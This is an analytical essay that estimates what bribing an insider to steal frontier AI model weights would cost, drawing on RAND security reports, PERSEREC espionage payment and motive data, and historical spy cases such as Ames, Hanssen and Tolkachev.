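# What Espionage and Trade-Secret Cases Reveal About the Cost of Stealing Frontier AI Model Weights

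## What would a thief be paying for, and what counts as the price?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best models at the time it was developed) are very expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy, which makes them an obvious target for rival companies, criminals and foreign governments. A thief can try to break into the developer's computers from outside or get the weights through an insider, meaning an employee, contractor or supplier's worker who already has legitimate access.

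The public record on stolen weights is thin. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, counts one leading model, arguably two, that had leaked irretrievably by then. Estimates of what an insider would cost therefore have to rely on older cases, in which spies sold government secrets and employees sold or took their employers' technology. To interpret the sums in those cases, we need to know what the buyer gets and which of several amounts people mean by "the price."

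### The file and what it cost to make

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies them by its weights in a long series of steps, and produces a score for each possible next fragment of text. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous body of text, until the scores become good predictions. Nearly all the developer's spending on data, research and computing goes into producing the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes of storage, and it expected them to grow substantially. One terabyte holds a few hundred films. The weights are small for something so expensive, but RAND considered them large enough to make unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent.

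Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training, but RAND lists two things the thief still needs to run the model. One is its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which a capable thief might work out from the weights themselves. The other is computing power. For light use, RAND put the cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. Serving a whole country's ministries or millions of customers would cost much more. *The finances of AI*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's costs, gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center.

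Published figures for the cost of training a frontier model differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The narrowest measure is the final training run, the computation that produces the weights. RAND cited $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. By those estimates, which cover only hardware and energy, the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as at the time of GPT-4.

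The computing cost of the final training run leaves out staff and, more importantly, the experiments that precede it. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put research staff at 29 to 49 percent of a frontier model's development cost. It also estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only some $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. If that ratio of ten to one still holds, a final run costing several hundred million dollars implies several billion dollars of research computing. The ratio comes from one company in one year, and some of the research serves more than one model, so the estimate should be no more precise than "billions". A company's total spending on computing would overstate the cost of development. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly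 $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, but that sum includes the cost of serving customers.

### Weights and know-how

A buyer might want the techniques and design know-how behind a model, which RAND calls algorithmic insights, rather than the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a companion to *Securing AI Model Weights*, applies the term to new architectures, methods of cleaning data, ways to improve a model after its main training, and ways to run it cheaply. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

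Stolen weights give the thief a finished model that is ready to run, while stolen insights help the thief build models, and a good insight carries over from each model to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who obtained the method before publication would have gained no model, but could have improved every model it trained from then on. However, an insight is worth little to a buyer without the chips, data and engineers to use it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, partly through algorithmic innovations, but it still needed a lot of hardware. Its much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million covered only the final run, and outside analysts put its total spending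 on hardware at well over $500 million.

The difference in form between weights and insights matters as much to the price as the difference in use. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights can be passed on in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. An engineer who changes employers takes some know-how along without copying anything, but nobody can memorize terabytes of weights. More people can therefore sell insights, and each of them runs less risk in doing so. Past thefts of company secrets mostly resemble the theft of insights, so the sums paid in them probably understate the price of weights.

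The two kinds of secret overlap, because weights reveal the architecture and some of the innovations that went into them. In an informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief would learn much more about how the developer did its research, unless the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents.

### Four different amounts

The price of stolen weights can mean any of four amounts. The *payment* is what the insider receives, in money, goods, a job or shares. The *minimum acceptable payment* is the least the insider would take, given the risk of getting caught and what they would then lose. The *attacker's cost* is everything the attacker spends or risks, including the search for a suitable person, failed approaches, the danger of exposure, the payment itself and the handling of the insider afterwards. The *value to the buyer* is what the weights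 are worth to whoever ends up with them. If court records give any of these amounts, it is usually the payment, which shows only that the insider's minimum was no higher.

A simple condition connects the payment with the minimum. An insider accepts if the payment exceeds the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the insider would then lose, plus the personal cost of the betrayal. In symbols:

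P > c × L + B

Here P is the payment, and c is the insider's estimate of the chance of getting caught. L is what the insider would lose if caught, including salary, unvested shares (shares the employee has yet to earn by staying) and liberty, with years in prison given a money value. B is the personal cost of betraying colleagues, employer or country. The right-hand side is the smallest payment the insider would accept.

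Suppose an engineer would lose $3 million if caught and sees a 5 percent chance of that happening. The expected loss is $150,000. If the betrayal itself feels as bad as losing another $50,000, the least the engineer would accept is $200,000. A foreign intelligence service pays $250,000. Its whole operation costs $5 million, including that payment, two years of staff pay and several failed approaches. If the weights are worth $1 billion to its government, the payment is a twentieth of the attacker's cost and one four-thousandth of the weights' value.

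The gap can be that wide because the condition does not include the value of the weights. An insider gives up a job and risks prison, but the billions spent on the model were someone else's money. The value does set a ceiling on the payment. In the example, the service would still come out ahead after paying the engineer $900 million, and an engineer who understood this could hold out for far more than $200,000. But someone with stolen goods cannot advertise for rival bids, every further contact raises the chance of getting caught, and the buyer may have other employees to turn to. The payment therefore depends on bargaining, and only actual cases can show where it falls between the floor and the ceiling. AI researchers may bargain harder than the average spy did, because they know quite well what the file is worth.

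B can be negative, because someone with a grievance against the employer, or a cause that the theft would serve, may get satisfaction from the act. If the same engineer had a B of minus $200,000, the minimum would fall to minus $50,000, so the engineer would do it for nothing. A small payment in an old case may therefore reflect the thief's anger or commitment more than a low price for secrets. A buyer who needs a particular employee, one with a good salary and no grudge, might have to pay much more. For some employees, B is presumably so high that no offer would reach it.

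The condition assumes the insider is indifferent to risk, but someone who dreads prison will want more than the expected loss. It also assumes the insider keeps the money after an arrest. If the authorities would confiscate it, the engineer has only a 95 percent chance of keeping it, and the minimum rises from $200,000 to about $210,500. Neither point changes the order of magnitude at a 5 percent risk, though both matter more as the risk grows. The formula is still useful for defense because an employer can act on each term. Higher pay raises L, monitoring and tighter access raise c, and vetting tries to keep out people for whom B is low or negative.

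The value to the buyer is the hardest of the four amounts to estimate, and the training cost is a poor proxy for it. A buyer compares stolen weights with the next best option, which may be a paid subscription, a freely downloadable model or a training program of its own. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay $100 million or more, but gives reasons for doubt. A thief could hardly undercut the original developer in selling access to the model, and freely available models may trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Banerjee argues that the stronger reasons to steal are strategic: to remove a model's safeguards for use in surveillance or weapons work, or to obtain an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

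Model weights lose value quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen thirteenfold per year since 2023 on five benchmarks. A government that steals a model today could probably run an equivalent one far more cheaply in a year. The billion dollars in the example would therefore make more sense for a state that needs the model soon than for one that can wait.

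### Who the attacker is

The cost of an attack depends heavily on who carries it out. Both RAND reports use a scale that sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
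| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with access built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

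RAND's five security levels correspond to the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders acting on their own account. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. RAND is more guarded about SL5, saying only that one could plausibly claim such a system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

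An insider can appear in more than one row of the table. RAND places a disgruntled employee in OC3 because such a person has few resources but a lot of access. If the same employee is paid by a foreign intelligence service, the theft is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, backed by that service's money and expertise. A company at SL3 has prepared for the disgruntled employee but may be unprepared for one working with a foreign service.

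The budgets can overstate what a theft would add to a state's spending. Security specialists often rate a defense by what it would cost to defeat, as when they say that a way of breaking into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. RAND warns that such figures are misleading for states. A state that already has the tools and reuses them pays only the marginal cost of one more attack, which is much lower than the full cost of building the capability and then attacking. RAND's example is a software flaw, but the reasoning also applies to people, because an intelligence service already employs recruiters and may have agents in place. If $4 million of the $5 million in the engineer's case went on staff whom the service would have employed anyway, the theft added $1 million to its spending.

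Using existing staff still has a marginal cost, because officers who spend two years on one engineer are unavailable for other work. The size of that cost depends on how many operations a service can run at once, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4-level operations every year. The payment to the insider, unlike the cost of staff, is a new expense each time, and past cases document it better than any other part of the cost.

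## How much have spies been paid for government secrets?

The largest public record of what insiders received for secrets comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps a database of Americans who spied. The US Defense Department founded PERSEREC in response to the scandal over John Walker, a Navy radioman whom the FBI arrested in 1985 after he had passed secrets to the Soviet Union for some 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes the 209 people in the database.

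### What 172 American spies received

PERSEREC's database includes people convicted of espionage, attempted espionage or conspiracy. It also includes people who were not convicted of these crimes but for whom there is clear evidence of spying, for instance because they defected, died, received immunity or pleaded guilty to a lesser offense. People charged as unregistered agents of a foreign power are included if they gathered information for it. The database draws mostly on newspapers, books and other open sources, so it records only payments that had become public. Herbig's payment figures cover 172 of the 209 people, grouped by the year they began spying.

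| Payment received | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (35%) | 41 (60%) | 34 (68%) | 94 (55%) |
| $50–$999 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 68 | 50 | 172 |

More than half of these people got nothing. Eighteen, about one in ten, received $100,000 or more, and four of those received at least $1 million. Among the 78 who did get money, the median lies somewhere between $10,000 and $99,999. (Herbig's text puts 22 people from the first period and 12 from the last between $10,000 and $100,000, but those counts also include the next band up, which runs to $999,999.)

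Herbig concludes that spying pays less than it used to. The share of people who received nothing nearly doubled, but the decline is less clear among those who were paid. Ten of the 35 paid spies in the first period received $100,000 or more, compared with five of 27 in the second and three of 16 in the third. The median payment falls in the same band in the first and last periods. If the sums are not adjusted for inflation, the real decline is steeper than these counts suggest. In 2026 dollars, $10,000 received in 1965 is worth about $100,000, while the same sum received in 2005 is worth about $17,000.

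Part of the rise in unpaid cases comes from a change in what the database counts. Classic espionage, the passing of national security secrets to a foreign government, accounts for about 95 percent of the people in the first two periods but only 78 percent in the third. The rest of the recent group include leakers, who gave documents to journalists and had no buyer, and people like John Reece Roth, a retired physics professor who put foreign graduate students on an Air Force drone project and took papers to China to present the findings. Neither kind of case is much help in estimating the price of a secret.

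The most recent figures are the least complete. The Washington Times (2008) reported that PERSEREC's previous study had found only five paid spies among the 37 who had begun spying since 1990. By 2017, that count of paid spies had risen to 16. Some of the additional spies may have begun after 2008, but others had begun earlier and had not yet been detected, and later investigations may add more.

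At the lower end, fairly small sums bought years of cooperation. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who returned to government in 2001, sold opinion papers for $800 to $1,500 each to Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman who supplied information to a Chinese intelligence contact. Prosecutors described the papers as thinly disguised versions of classified reports. Fondren wrote 30 of them between 1997 and 2008, which would have earned him $24,000 to $45,000 at those rates.

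Kuo had a second source, a Pentagon weapons analyst named Gregg Bergersen. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of folded bills into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Kuo also paid for Bergersen's trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there, and told Bergersen he might become a partner in a consulting firm. A table of payments can easily miss benefits like these and so understate what the buyer spent.

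### The best-documented sellers

The four people who made at least $1 million were Walker, Larry Wu-Tai Chin, Clyde Conrad and Aldrich Ames. Chin was a CIA translator who worked for China. Conrad, an Army sergeant in West Germany, sold NATO war plans to Hungary. Ames, a CIA counterintelligence officer, worked for the Soviet Union and then Russia. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, also worked for the Soviet Union and then Russia. He received less than the other four, but his payments are unusually well documented.

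The table below converts what the spies received into rounded 2026 dollars, using US consumer prices. For Walker, Conrad and Chin, only the million-dollar minimum is certain. The conversion uses prices in the year of their arrest, which understates the value because dollars they received earlier were worth more.

| Seller | Years active | Received | Promised or held in escrow | Received, in 2026 dollars |
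|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–1994 | $2.7 million | $1.9 million | About $7 million |
| Hanssen | 1979–1981, 1985–1991, 1999–2001 | Over $600,000 | At least $800,000 | About $1.7 million |
| Walker | Late 1960s–1985 | At least $1 million | Unknown | At least $3 million |
| Conrad | Mid-1970s–1980s | At least $1 million | Unknown | At least $2.8 million |
| Chin | Early 1950s or before–1985 | At least $1 million | Unknown | At least $3 million |

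Published totals for Ames differ mainly because some include money he never received. Guinness World Records, in *Highest sum paid for a single piece of intelligence*, gives $4.6 million. The FBI calculated that he received $2.7 million in cash and was promised $1.9 million more. The Moscow Times, in *The Spy Plot Thickens*, puts his worth to the KGB at $2.5 million. Ames volunteered in April 1985, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) dates his arrest to February 21, 1994. The $2.7 million in cash averages about $300,000 a year over those nearly nine years.

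According to Herbig, Ames's ostensible aim was to get $50,000 (about $150,000 in 2026 dollars) to pay off his debts. That is much closer to the minimum he would have accepted than the $2.7 million he was paid. The KGB presumably paid the rest because he kept delivering secrets and it wanted him to continue.

Hanssen's pay followed a similar course. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, 2003) breaks it down by period. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, paid him at least $21,000 between 1979 and 1981. When he resumed spying in 1985, he went to the KGB, partly because it paid more, and by 1991 he had received at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. In 1999, deep in debt, he set a target of about $100,000 and collected half of it. The FBI found another $50,000 left for him at a drop site six days before it arrested him in February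 2001.

Hanssen was paid little relative to what he gave away. In *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, the FBI's sworn case for arresting Hanssen, Pluta counts more than 6,000 pages handed over from 1985 on, or roughly $100 per page. The Inspector General estimated that Hanssen's second period of spying alone did hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of damage to US intelligence programs and contributed to the execution of at least three agents. The KGB's payments in that period come to well under 1 percent of the financial damage, though damage to the victim is not the same as value to the buyer.

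A damaging secret could sell for much less if the seller had nothing more to offer. In 1978 William Kampiles, a junior former CIA employee, sold the Soviet Union the manual for the KH-11, an American spy satellite. The Moscow Times gives the price as $3,000, about $15,000 in 2026 dollars. It adds that the loss helped convince some American analysts that the Soviet Union was systematically deceiving them about its missiles. Kampiles had only one document to sell, while Ames could keep supplying the names of people spying on the Soviet Union.

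Both Ames and Hanssen were also working partly for money they never received. The KGB's successor told Hanssen that his escrow account in a Moscow bank was worth at least $800,000, a figure he could not check. This arrangement suits the buyer, who has to pay only if the spy gets away safely. The total in a court record may therefore include money the seller never received.

### Cases since 2015

Most of the espionage payments the US Justice Department has made public since 2015 fall in the middle of Herbig's range. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer convicted in 2018 of spying for China, received $25,000. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst sentenced to seven years in April 2025, received about $42,000 for at least 92 documents. Two Navy sailors who gave information to Chinese intelligence officers received less. Wenheng Zhao received $14,866 in at least 14 payments, and Jinchao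 Wei, whom a jury convicted in August 2025, received about $12,000.

Ron Rockwell Hansen, a former Defense Intelligence Agency officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to attempted espionage for China. Prosecutors traced at least $800,000 from China to him, but he also had business dealings there, so some of that money may not have been payment for secrets.

The $100,000 paid to Jonathan Toebbe came from the FBI, so it does not show what a real buyer would spend. Toebbe, a Navy nuclear engineer, offered a foreign government secrets about submarine reactors and wanted $5 million in all. That government passed his letter to the FBI, whose agents posed as the buyer and paid him in cryptocurrency in 2021 for his first deliveries. Investigators in a sting choose a sum that will produce evidence, and they have no use for the secret itself. The payment does give some idea of what the seller would accept,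 although Toebbe handed over his first files expecting much more.

### What the CIA paid Adolf Tolkachev

Most payment figures come from the seller's side, usually after an arrest. The case of Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar at a Moscow research institute, is unusual because the buyer's account is public. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) gives the CIA's account, based on the agency's files.

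Tolkachev approached the CIA's Moscow chief in January 1977 and kept trying for more than a year, while headquarters worried that he might be a KGB trap. A CIA officer first met him in person on New Year's Day 1979. By then he had shown that he could supply details of Soviet radar and weapons systems that the Americans could not get elsewhere, so he was in a strong position to bargain.

In April 1979 he offered to hand over information in seven stages over 12 years, with a payment after each. He suggested tens of thousands of rubles for what he had already supplied. He also mentioned a sum "in six figures", to match what he believed the Americans had given Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976. The CIA approved rubles worth almost $100,000, about $450,000 in 2026 dollars.

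In October Tolkachev replied that by six figures he had meant six zeroes. He had heard on the radio that Belenko's defection would force the Soviet Union to spend $3 billion on re-equipping the MiG-25. Since he was supplying the secrets of the new equipment, he thought "several million dollars" was a reasonable price, based on their value to the buyer. In December he conceded that his demands had been unrealistic and accepted a little over 100,000 rubles. He said he would store the cash, which he wanted as proof that the CIA valued his work.

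Tolkachev normally earned about 350 rubles a month, nearly three times the average Soviet salary, so that one payment equaled almost 24 years of his pay. The following May, he and the CIA also agreed on an annual salary. He would get $200,000 for 1979, the same as the US president, and more for each later year in which he kept producing intelligence. The CIA held most of the money in escrow at 8.75 percent interest, for use if he and his family moved to the United States. By December 1983 the account held over $1 million, more than $3 million in 2026 dollars.

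Even paying him the interest was difficult. In 1981 the CIA handed him rubles worth over $40,000 at the official exchange rate. He pointed out that the black-market rate would have given him more than four times as many rubles, and the agency agreed to use that rate from the following year. Its officers then worried that so much cash would expose him, so they searched antique shops in seven cities for old Russian jewelry he could pass off as an inheritance. He bought a car and a country house. In April 1983, a leak inquiry at his institute convinced him he was about to be arrested, so he drove the money to the country house and burned it, along with his spying equipment.

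A former CIA officer betrayed him, the KGB caught him in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed him the next year. He had turned down the CIA's escape plans because his family did not want to leave, so he never reached the country where most of his money was held.

The CIA paid Tolkachev much less than his information was worth. A 1980 Defense Department memorandum credited him with helping to shape billions of dollars' worth of American military research. If his information improved the use of even $1 billion by 1 percent, it was worth $10 million, several times what the CIA had promised him by then. His pay was only part of the CIA's costs. Its officers met him in person more than 20 times, and its technicians made him miniature cameras and forged building passes. At one point the agency estimated that 11 people would need seven or eight weeks to work through a backlog of his material.

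### Why one file fetched $7 million

In November 2000 the FBI reportedly paid Aleksandr Shcherbakov, a former KGB officer, $7 million (about $13 million in 2026 dollars) for a file on a spy whom the KGB knew only as "Ramon Garcia". The file led the FBI to Hanssen. The payment was more than ten times what Hanssen had received for all his years of spying.

The $7 million price is less certain than the purchase itself. An FBI press release confirms that original Russian documents were the turning point in the case. The price seems to come from David Wise, an author who specialized in espionage, and already appears in Penguin Random House's description of his 2002 book, *Spy*. Stein (2018), in *Riddle Resolved*, reports that Wise's last book named Shcherbakov as the seller.

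Guinness World Records lists the deal as the largest of its kind and gives the fullest account of the bargaining. During the 1990s, FBI agents approached current and former Russian intelligence officers and offered $1 million, plus resettlement in the United States, for any clue to the spy's identity, but nobody accepted. Shcherbakov had secretly copied the file before leaving the service in 1995 and stored the copy in his mother's garage. By 2000 his export business had failed, and he was divorced and in debt to organized crime. He still held out for months and got seven times the standing offer.

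The price was high partly because the file was complete. The $1 million would have bought a hint, which the FBI would still have had to investigate. A hint could also mislead, and the FBI had already spent three years pursuing an innocent CIA officer. Shcherbakov's documents covered Hanssen's whole career as a spy, and the FBI could check them against its own records of what had leaked. Identifying Hanssen would also stop ongoing losses.

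The timing of payment also mattered. Ames and Hanssen kept their salaries and sold secrets in installments, so no single payment had to make up for a lost career. The KGB could also judge each delivery before paying for the next. Shcherbakov had one thing to sell, and selling it meant leaving Russia for good, at the risk of a treason conviction or assassination. In the earlier formula, L is what the insider stands to lose. For Shcherbakov, part of that loss was certain, and a single payment had to cover all of it.

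He also knew the whole file was worth more than $1 million, because the FBI had offered that much for a hint. The FBI had no other seller to turn to. Because the FBI was moving him to the United States, he could spend the money openly, unlike Tolkachev. The record does not show how much each of these advantages added to the price.

Some of the circumstances behind the FBI's $7 million payment would also apply to an employee selling model weights. The employee could deliver the weights all at once, and someone who expected to be identified afterwards would want enough money to live on abroad. But several employees may have access to the same weights, so a buyer could have alternatives that the FBI lacked. The weights also lose value as newer models appear. The $7 million is therefore better evidence of how high the price of a single delivery can go than of what a typical insider would demand.

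### How the gaps in the record distort the price

Of the 94 people in Herbig's data who received nothing, the authorities intercepted 46 before they could pass information. Counting these 46 as sales at a price of zero makes secrets look cheaper than they were. Many of them may have wanted a lot of money, but the table does not record what they asked for.

Another 24 of the 94 acted out of ideology or loyalty to another country or cause and sought no payment. Their zeros are actual prices, and they show that a buyer can get some secrets without paying for them, though collecting them still takes effort. But averaging these people with the sellers would understate what a buyer has to pay to persuade someone who lacks such a motive.

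Without those two groups, 102 people remain, and 78 of them (about three-quarters) received money. The share who received $100,000 or more rises from 10 to 18 percent. Herbig doesn't explain why the other 24 went unpaid. Payments to the 37 people outside the table could raise or lower these figures.

These totals leave out spies who were never caught. Their absence probably makes the totals too low, because undetected spies can keep collecting payments that an arrest would have ended. But the totals could instead be too high, since unexplained wealth attracts attention and may make well-paid spies easier to catch. In 1990 Hanssen's brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash that Hanssen's wife had found, but the supervisor took no action. The two best-documented purchases by American agencies, from Tolkachev and Shcherbakov, were both larger than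 almost anything in Herbig's table. Those cases became public because they were exceptional, so they cannot show whether the totals are too low or too high.

Treating every recorded payment as the least a spy would accept can also overestimate what it took to get the best-paid spies started. Ames received $2.7 million, about 50 times what he first wanted.

The most serious gap in the data, for estimating what a particular employee would demand, is the lack of people who refused. They seldom appear in court records, and they would include the people with the highest minimum prices. In a rare documented example, Russian officers turned down $1 million and a new life in the United States during the FBI's search for Hanssen, though some may have had nothing to sell. The median payment of $10,000 to $99,999 therefore describes only people who agreed to sell, and could be far too low for an employee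 whom the buyer has chosen in advance.

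## How often is money the reason?

Before using past payments to estimate the cost of stealing model weights, we need to know how many spies were motivated by money. If an insider acted on a grudge or an ideological belief instead, the payment wasn't the price of the theft.

### Sorting the motives

The best-known scheme for classifying spies' motives is MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or other coercion) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) traces it to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. Charney and Irvin regard it as conventional wisdom rather than research, with categories so broad that analysts risk making a case fit the label.

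MICE also has no clear place for two common motives. One is disgruntlement, usually resentment over treatment at work. The other is ingratiation, the wish to please someone such as a spouse, a lover or the spy's handler. An analyst could count both as ego, but a resentful employee may approach a buyer unprompted, while ingratiation depends on a relationship that someone has to build.

Herbig counts both separately. She replaces ideology with "divided loyalties", which covers any country or cause that an American puts before the United States. She adds recognition, which is the wish for status or a better career. This motive recurs in thefts of company secrets.

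For each of the 209 people in PERSEREC's database, her coders recorded a main motive (the only one or the strongest) and any lesser ones. In each cell of the table below, the first number is how many people had that motive as their main one, and the second is how many had it at all.

| Motive (main / any part) | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) | All (209 people) |
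|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 / 41 | 47 / 58 | 25 / 37 | 102 / 136 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 / 17 | 13 / 18 | 24 / 30 | 52 / 65 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 / 17 | 5 / 22 | 10 / 20 | 27 / 59 |
| Ingratiation | 5 / 6 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 22 | 19 / 40 |
| Coercion | 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 5 / 11 |
| Thrills | 1 / 10 | 1 / 10 | 0 / 5 | 2 / 25 |
| Recognition | 0 / 2 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 18 | 2 / 27 |

Money was the main motive for just under half of these people and played some part for about two-thirds. It peaked in the 1980s, when it was the main motive for nearly two-thirds. *Decade of the Spy*, a chapter of an official counterintelligence history, describes Americans who spied then as driven by money rather than ideology. Among people who began after 1990, divided loyalties were the main motive almost as often as money. Money was the only motive for 20 people in the first period and 26 in the second,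 but just seven in the third.

These changes were hard to foresee. Taylor and Snow (1997) thought that money and disgruntlement were becoming more important while ideology and ingratiation were fading. In Herbig's later data, divided loyalties, ingratiation and recognition have grown the most.

Herbig's summary overstates the decline of money as a motive. It lists money as a motive for 28 percent of recent spies, but that figure is money's share of all recorded motives. The coders recorded an average of 1.5 motives per person in the first period and 2.0 in the third, so money's share would have shrunk even if the same proportion of spies had been motivated by it. Money was a motive for 60 percent of spies in the first period, 78 percent in the second and 55 percent in the third.

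The leakers and other newer types of offender in the database account for part of the rise in divided loyalties as a motive, and perhaps for part of the decline in money as one. Herbig also points to easier travel and communication, and to more people with foreign ties in sensitive jobs. Immigration cannot be the whole explanation, because the share with divided loyalties also rose among spies born in the United States, from about 16 percent before 1990 to 30 percent afterwards.

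### Why stated motives are weak evidence

The coders worked mostly from public sources and did not interview the spies. They preferred evidence from the time of the crime, but for some spies they had only the spy's own statements after arrest. Herbig calls the ranking of motives subjective and inexact.

A prisoner has good reasons to change his account of why he did it. A judge may be more lenient toward someone who acted from principle or illness, and the prisoner may want to think better of himself. Bergersen, the Pentagon analyst whom the FBI filmed taking cash, denied at trial that he had done it for money and blamed his addictions to alcohol and gambling. Herbig's coders still ranked money as his main motive, followed by his wish to please Kuo and his hope of a better career.

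The coders may also have erred in the other direction, giving money too much weight for people who took it but acted for other reasons. Investigators can find traces of cash, but a private grudge may leave none.

A spy's motives can also change. By 2001, 17 people in the database had admitted that money kept them spying after they had started for another reason. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, one of the four Americans known to have made at least $1 million, seems to have begun working for the Chinese Communists as an idealistic student. So even a spy who made a lot of money may have started for another reason.

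### Volunteers and recruits

Of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known, 120 (58 percent) volunteered, meaning they offered secrets without being asked. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the others, and friends or relatives recruited 30.

Herbig does not break down motives by route, but the routes can be compared using the 2001 version of the database, which covers 150 people. The percentages below add up to more than 100 because many people had several motives.

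| Motive, in any part | Volunteers (94 people) | Recruited by friends or family (22 people) | Recruited by a foreign service (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 71% | 68% | 66% |
| Divided loyalties | 19% | 18% | 31% |
| Disgruntlement | 39% | 5% | 13% |
| Ingratiation | 12% | 55% | 6% |
| Coercion | 0% | 5% | 22% |

Money mattered about equally often among volunteers, people recruited by friends or family, and people recruited by foreign services, but their other motives differed. Volunteers were much more likely to have a grievance, and people recruited by friends or family often wanted to please them. Foreign services found more recruits with divided loyalties and coerced some others, though the groups are small and coercion has nearly vanished since. Herbig attributes its decline to the fall of the Iron Curtain, after which relatives in Eastern Europe were no longer potential hostages,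 and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which removed a common basis for blackmail.

With a volunteer, the buyer avoids the search and the failed approaches, but has to work out whether the offer is a trap, as the CIA did with Tolkachev. Volunteers also choose when to come forward and can offer only what they have. A government that wants a particular model's weights may therefore have to recruit someone, so the last column is probably the closest match to that case. Two-thirds of those recruits had money among their motives. Their handlers presumably chose them because they seemed likely to accept, so the figure doesn't show how many other employees would have accepted.

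Money was also a more common motive among would-be spies who failed. In the 2001 data, it was a motive for 34 of the 39 people whom the authorities intercepted before they passed any information, but for only 70 of the 111 who did pass information. Counting everyone who tried to spy therefore overstates how often money was a motive in cases where secrets were lost.

### Debt, divorce and a sense of failure

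Herbig's coders also looked for personal troubles in the months before the spying began. Debt was by far the most common, reported for 68 of the 209 people, or about a third. Twenty had marital problems, 20 had started an affair, and 19 had separated or divorced. An immediate financial crisis seemed to set off the espionage for 16 people, and a conflict at work or in a relationship for another 16. Herbig cites the psychologist Terry Thompson, who separates the crisis that builds up over time from the trigger that makes a person act. During a divorce, for example, the trigger might be one more lawyer's bill.

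These numbers lack a comparison group. Many people with access to secrets have debts or get divorced, and hardly any of them spy. Taylor and Snow estimate that less than 1 in 100,000 people with classified access ever commit treason. If a tenth of everyone with access had trouble with debt, people in debt would be more than three times as likely to spy as the average, but their chance would still be only about 1 in 30,000. That is too low to identify future spies by their debts, even though debt helps explain why known spies chose to spy.

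Interviews show in more detail how people reached that decision. After the Walker case, American intelligence agencies set up Project Slammer, whose researchers interviewed and tested convicted spies and spoke to people who knew them. According to Charney and Irvin, the first group was 30 spies who agreed to take part. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) covers only men, most of them volunteers.

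These men recalled thinking that they were special and deserving, and that they were in a bad situation with no easier way out. They saw espionage as a victimless crime. They also found the safeguards easy to get around, and reasoned that important information would have been better protected. Weak security may therefore lower both the perceived chance of getting caught and the personal toll of the betrayal (c and B in the earlier formula). Almost all of them first thought of spying after reaching a position of trust, so a check at hiring could not have uncovered a plan.

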